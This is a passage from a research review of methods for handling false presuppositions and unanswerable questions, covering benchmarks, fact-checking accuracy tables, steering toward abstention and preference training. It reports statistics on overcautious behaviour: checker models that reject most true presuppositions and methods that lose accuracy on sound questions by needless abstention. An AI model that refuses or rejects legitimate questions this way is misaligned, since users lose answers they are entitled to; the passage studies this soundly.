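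Wang and colleagues compared many published methods for handling false presuppositions, using four benchmarks and models from several companies. Some methods change the prompt, while others extract a question's presuppositions and check each one, with or without documents. In nearly every setting, methods that did better on questions with false presuppositions did worse on questions without them.

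The researchers also combined the two scores according to how common each kind of question is:

overall score = 0.13 × score on false-presupposition questions + 0.87 × score on sound questions

With these weights, a method that gains one point on false presuppositions can lose at most 0.15 points on sound questions before its overall score falls. None of the methods stayed within this limit, and answering every question gave the best overall score. This result depends on treating both kinds of mistake as equally bad. In medicine, accepting a false assumption may be much worse than questioning a true one, and more than 13% of questions may contain a false assumption.

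The main weakness was the fact-checking step. To isolate it, Wang and colleagues gave models correctly extracted presuppositions and asked for a verdict of true or false. They used presuppositions about cancer and about facts from Wikidata, an open database:

| Checker | Cancer: false ones rejected | Cancer: true ones accepted | Wikidata: false ones rejected | Wikidata: true ones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
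| Gemini 3 Flash, no documents | 93% | 33% | 92% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, web search | 96% | 31% | 94% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B, four passages | 94% | 42% | 95% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, four passages | 97% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

On the cancer questions, several of these checkers come close to calling everything false, which would reject 100% of the false presuppositions and accept none of the true ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models reject whatever they can't prove. Letting Gemini 3 Flash reason first didn't help. Without documents, it accepted 22% of the true cancer presuppositions when it reasoned first and 33% when it didn't.

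This kind of checker also has only two verdicts, true and false, so it would probably call the meditation detail false even though the text leaves it open. A third verdict, "not confirmed", would let the checker label such a detail accurately, but it could still give that verdict to details the text does confirm.

Adding categories to a prompt can also make a model perform worse. Madiraju told Gemma-4-E2B to label each question before replying, as one to answer, clarify or reject. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8% to 39.2%, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly labeled for rejection fell from 30% to 5%. The test used one prompt and one small model, so a better prompt or a stronger model might avoid the problem.

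### Changing the model itself

Researchers can also push a model toward abstaining by altering its hidden states while it runs, a method called steering. When Lavi and colleagues added their unanswerability direction strongly enough, the models abstained in 96% of cases. Removing the direction made the models answer even when the text was insufficient. Steering can therefore control how often a model abstains, but another method still has to determine when it should.

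*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) shows that a model's certainty limits how much steering can increase abstention. The researchers steered three models toward "unknown" on general-knowledge questions. Abstention rose by 18 to 44 points among wrong answers the models were unsure about, but by only 2 to 5 points among confident wrong answers. A model that finds the parent question's answer in an article may well be confident in it, in which case steering would do little to increase abstention on uncertain specificity questions.

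#### Training on details that nobody recorded

Zheng and colleagues trained models to abstain as part of teaching them about invented events. They used preference training, in which a model is given a question with two replies and learns to make the preferred reply more likely relative to the other.

For "hyperspecific" questions about unrecorded details, and for questions about people or events the training never covered, the preferred reply was an abstention and the rejected one was a made-up answer. When a question did have an answer, the preferred reply gave it, and the rejected replies included needless abstentions, so a model couldn't succeed by abstaining on everything.

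The training data mixed these pairs with general examples that had nothing to do with the invented events. This is how often each model abstained on the 258 unanswerable questions in ParallelAbstain:

| Model | Before training | Trained on event data only | Trained on event and general data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.0% | 69.0% | 83.3% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 77.1% | 62.8% | 65.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.7% | 72.5% | 74.8% |

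With the full mixture, Gemma improved by 8 points and Llama by only 2 (six questions), while OLMo got 11 points worse. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of general knowledge for language models, fell slightly, by 0.7 to 3.6 points.

The figures don't isolate the effect of the abstention pairs, because the same training also taught the models 542 new facts. Learning to answer questions about invented events may have made the models more willing to answer unanswerable ones, and the abstention pairs may have only partly offset this. Training on event data alone reduced abstention in two of the three models, even though that data included the abstention pairs.

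This lesson applies only indirectly to uncertain specificity questions, because the models had to remember the facts instead of reading them in a text, and the hyperspecific questions asked for a detail instead of assuming it.

Training aimed at assumed details would need different pairs. For the meditation question, the preferred reply would point out that the articles don't mention meditation, and the rejected reply would give the parent question's answer without comment. The parent question would need its own pair, with that answer preferred and an abstention rejected. Without this second pair, a model could learn to abstain whenever a question is long or detailed.
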